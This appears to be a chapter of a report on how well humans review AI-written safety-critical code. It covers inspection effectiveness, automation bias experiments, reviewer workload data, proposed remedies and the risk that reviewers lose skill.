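Michael Fagan developed formal software inspections at IBM and described them in 1976. Participants study the work product alone before they go through it together. In 1986 he reported that inspections had found 82% of the defects in an insurance program, 93% in an IBM program and over half in a much larger banking system.

These are percentages of the known defects. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks* treats the effectiveness of a check as the probability that it finds a given defect, which also depends on the defects nobody has found yet. Suppose an inspection finds 40 defects, and testers and users later find another 10. The inspection appears to have found 80% of the defects, but if 30 more remain hidden, it found only 50%.

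Published industry figures for the share of defects that inspections find range from roughly 20% to over 80%. They differ partly because companies count defects differently and partly because some defects are much easier to see. Any attentive reader can notice that a requirement lacks a unit, but only someone who knows the cutting machine will ask how long its blade takes to stop. According to the consultancy Process Impact, inspections tend to reveal different kinds of error from tests. A good result for one kind of error is therefore weak evidence about another.

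In 2009 Kemerer and Paulk analysed records from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own work. They found more defects in slower reviews, even after allowing for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, the programmers found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. An independent reviewer might do better, but would first have to understand the work.

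Reviewers find most defects while preparing alone, before the meeting. In a study of 50 industrial design inspections, they first found only about 5% of the defects at the meeting, although another estimate was 25%. In experiments with requirements inspections, participants failed to report some defects they had noticed while preparing, which cancelled out the meeting's gains. An unprepared reviewer therefore adds little by attending.

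An experiment with experienced developers found that changing the size of the inspection team or the number of sessions made no significant difference to defect detection. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) examined the large differences that remained, and found that the particular reviewers, code authors and pieces of code explained much more of the variation than the structure of the inspection did. This supports the standards' emphasis on competence, but also means that two reviews can follow the same procedure and differ greatly in what they find.

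### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, but students whose aid failed to report those events responded to only 59%. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed the correct information.

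Experts do better but still make mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

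When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced group, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These results may not apply to software, where a reviewer can often run the program to settle a doubt.

In another cockpit experiment, which Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Pairs of people made as many errors as individuals. Engineers who start from an AI reviewer's findings are prone to errors of omission when the reviewer fails to flag a defect, so training or working in pairs may not help them catch it.

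A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both novices and experts. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review attributed the bias to how people allocate attention. If a machine is usually right, it is often sensible to focus on something else, which may be why telling people to be careful has limited effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A code reviewer faces a similar temptation to approve a faulty change, since approving it takes one click and rejecting it may mean an hour of explanation.

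*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify. An agent's fluent account of why its code is correct may therefore help a reviewer less than a short test whose results the reviewer can work out by hand.

### Experiments with AI-written work

The evidence is mixed on whether labelling code as AI-written makes reviewers more careful. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision to a piece of code. They varied whether the revision was correct, how complex the code was, and whether the label named a human or an AI as the source. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically detectable effect.

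*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI did not change the engineers' ratings, but they rated the same code higher when the author appeared to be senior. Putting a senior engineer's name on an AI agent's work could therefore lead reviewers to overrate it.

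Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began to require at least one comment. A blank review may only mean that the volunteer was in a hurry, as engineers at work often are.

Results from a smaller experiment were more favourable to labelling code as AI-written. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 28 students as they checked and repaired code. The students often did not recognise AI-written code unless someone told them. Those who knew were better at finding and repairing errors, but reported a heavier mental workload. Perhaps labels are more helpful to people who have to get the code working than to people who only approve it.

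In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested AI as an assistant for people reviewing requirements that did not come from an AI. In two sessions a week apart, 34 students inspected the requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. Each document had about 40 requirements, roughly half of them with a flaw such as a vague pronoun or a contradictory number. With ChatGPT, the students' average detection score, which accounted for both missed flaws and false alarms, was about 8% lower, and they saved no significant time.

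The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance. The participants were also novices using models from 2025, which are far weaker than today's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an experienced verifier with a current model, but it shows that a company cannot assume a person with an AI assistant will find more than the same person would alone.

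No published experiment seems to measure how well people review AI-written hazard analyses. Tetteh and colleagues include the responsible engineer in their analysis of AI hazard-analysis tools, alongside the model and the software that checks its output. Their analysis helps identify what could go wrong among the three, but it does not measure how often an engineer would notice a missing hazard.

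### What reviewers say and what they do

In surveys, engineers say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are code changes proposed for colleagues to review. About 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. When part of a change remained uncertain, 44% said they would usually block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had. AUMOVIO's developers were similarly cautious about generated code.

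Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in a large set of GitHub projects received no review. Other AI agents dominated the reviews that took place, and people often gave the agent instructions instead of evaluating the code separately.

People who do review AI-written code may spend longer on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This could reflect closer attention, poorer code or both. None of these projects had to follow a safety standard, so the findings apply to optional or hurried review and don't show what would be acceptable on an ASIL D project.

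### How long a full review takes

At 150 lines an hour, close to the rates Fagan recommended, one reviewer would need about 67 hours to read 10,000 new lines once. That doesn't include reviewing the requirements and tests or rereading the corrections. Someone who can read closely for ten hours a week alongside other work would need nearly seven weeks. If an agent produced 10,000 lines every week, the project would need about seven such reviewers. NVIDIA's case for automated review starts from similar arithmetic.

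Reviewers who read faster will finish sooner but probably find fewer faults. Suppose the 10,000 lines contain 100 faults, and a reviewer finds 60 of them at 150 lines an hour but only 30 at 600. The faster review saves 50 hours but leaves 70 faults in the code instead of 40, and the review report may look the same either way.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a business software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

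| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects that take longer to appear. A business software company can usually repair a fault within days, while a fault in a braking system may stay hidden until a rare combination of events causes a crash.

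For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including business software, cars, defence and aviation. Those in business software said the burden of checking AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to review it. An architect of driver-assistance software thought the main problem was instead that methods for showing a system is safe lag behind what companies deploy. The complaint about review capacity is opinion from a small sample, but it agrees with He and colleagues' measurements.

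Even AI meant to help can take up reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool that wrote a correction for each reviewer comment. Reviewers felt responsible for checking these corrections too and spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. The extra time disappeared when the tool hid the corrections from reviewers by default.

### Remedies and their costs

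The simplest remedy is to give people less to review at a time. In *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, an experiment with 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewers found a larger share of the defects in small changes than in large ones. But *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019) found that splitting up a large change led to fewer false alarms without helping reviewers find more real problems. Splitting also does not reduce the total number of lines, and someone still has to check how the parts work together.

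Checklists take little effort, but they may help less than their popularity suggests. In one experiment with requirements, reviewers with a general checklist found no more faults than reviewers without one. Reviewers who each had specific questions about one class of fault found about 35% more. In an experiment with design documents, teams whose members each read from a particular viewpoint, such as a tester's, found 41% more defects than teams with checklists. But someone has to write these questions for each kind of product and train people to use them.

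A reviewer can also decide what the answer should be before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. An engineer could list a machine's hazards first, then compare that list with the AI's. This takes almost as long as doing the analysis without AI, so it makes most sense for a few critical decisions.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes directing reviewers' attention to the riskiest code. In workshops with 17 practitioners, trust received 12 of the 17 votes for problems that participants considered dangerous. An agent presents routine and doubtful code with the same confidence, so reviewers cannot tell which parts need the most care. Seven of the practitioners returned to help design a tool that shows the reviewer an overview of the change, then single files, then small groups of related lines. The tool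 rates the risk of files and lines, and an AI "judge" flags possible problems with traffic-light markers.

The researchers then showed an animated prototype to practitioners and analysed 43 survey responses, after discarding 54 that appeared to be AI-generated. Of the respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code was trustworthy. Nobody used the tool on real work or measured how many defects it helped people find. Its green lights could encourage errors of omission if reviewers skipped code that the tool marked as safe.

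Planting faults, the test suggested earlier for NVIDIA's tool, would also show whether reviewers still read code properly, but a precise estimate requires many planted faults. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. With one planted fault in every 500 lines, even this rough estimate requires 10,000 lines and about 67 hours of reading. The project also has to remove every planted fault before release.

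Reviewers may resent being tested with planted faults, or start to hunt for those instead of real ones. Under NASA's guidance on inspections, nobody should use the defects found to evaluate the author, and software assurance staff independently evaluate how effective the inspections are. A company would find it easier to get honest results if it had a similar rule against using the test results to evaluate reviewers.

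Some teams would rather review the specification and the test evidence than read every line of code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives some support for this. In one experiment, AI reviewers looked for planted bugs that broke rules specific to the field. One such bug scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the hour and cycle limits had passed, although either should have been enough. The reviewers' detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. Executable examples of the required behaviour could catch such bugs every time, but the researchers had written them to target those exact defects. A real team would have to think of the right examples without knowing what the defects were.

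DO-178C also limits this approach. At Levels A to C, a project can replace the source code review only with a qualified tool or another method that its certification authority accepts. Reviewing the specification more closely is still worthwhile.

Finally, a company can limit how much code its agents produce. Three reviewers who each read for two hours a day, at 150 lines an hour, can cover 900 lines a day. Any code beyond that should wait. The company gives up some of the speed it bought the tools for, which makes the limit hard to defend near a deadline. But the limit is the only one of these remedies that directly keeps the amount of code within what people have time to read.

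### Staying competent without writing code

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work. A banking engineer told Bosch and colleagues that people who leave their core thinking to AI lose the ability to evaluate its output. Another interviewee expected senior engineers to become more productive and juniors, who don't understand enough to check generated code, to fall behind. If they are right, a company that has enough good reviewers today could have too few in ten years.

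Two experiments partly support this concern for beginners. In Broccia and colleagues' study, students who first inspected requirements without ChatGPT improved by about 12% in the second session, while those who started with it improved by about 7%. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored 50% on average in a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. Both experiments measured learning over a short time, so they do not show whether the beginners would catch up later.

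The best evidence on whether experienced people lose skill after they start using AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system for finding growths. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, and differences between the patients may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that skilled people can get worse at a task they have done for years.

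A reviewer of AI-written code has to notice plausible mistakes in a kind of work that the reviewer no longer does. Software engineers may adapt to this. Most stopped writing assembly language when compilers became reliable, and they could still build safe systems. Many good safety assessors also do not write code every day. But reviewing AI-written code differs from relying on a compiler, because a compiler follows fixed rules and engineers rarely have to check its output line by line.

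Competence records may not show that an engineer has lost skill. An engineer who programmed for 15 years and then approved an agent's code for five has 20 years of relevant experience on paper. A company could have its reviewers write some safety-related code themselves each month and compare how well they find planted faults from year to year. This takes working time, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.
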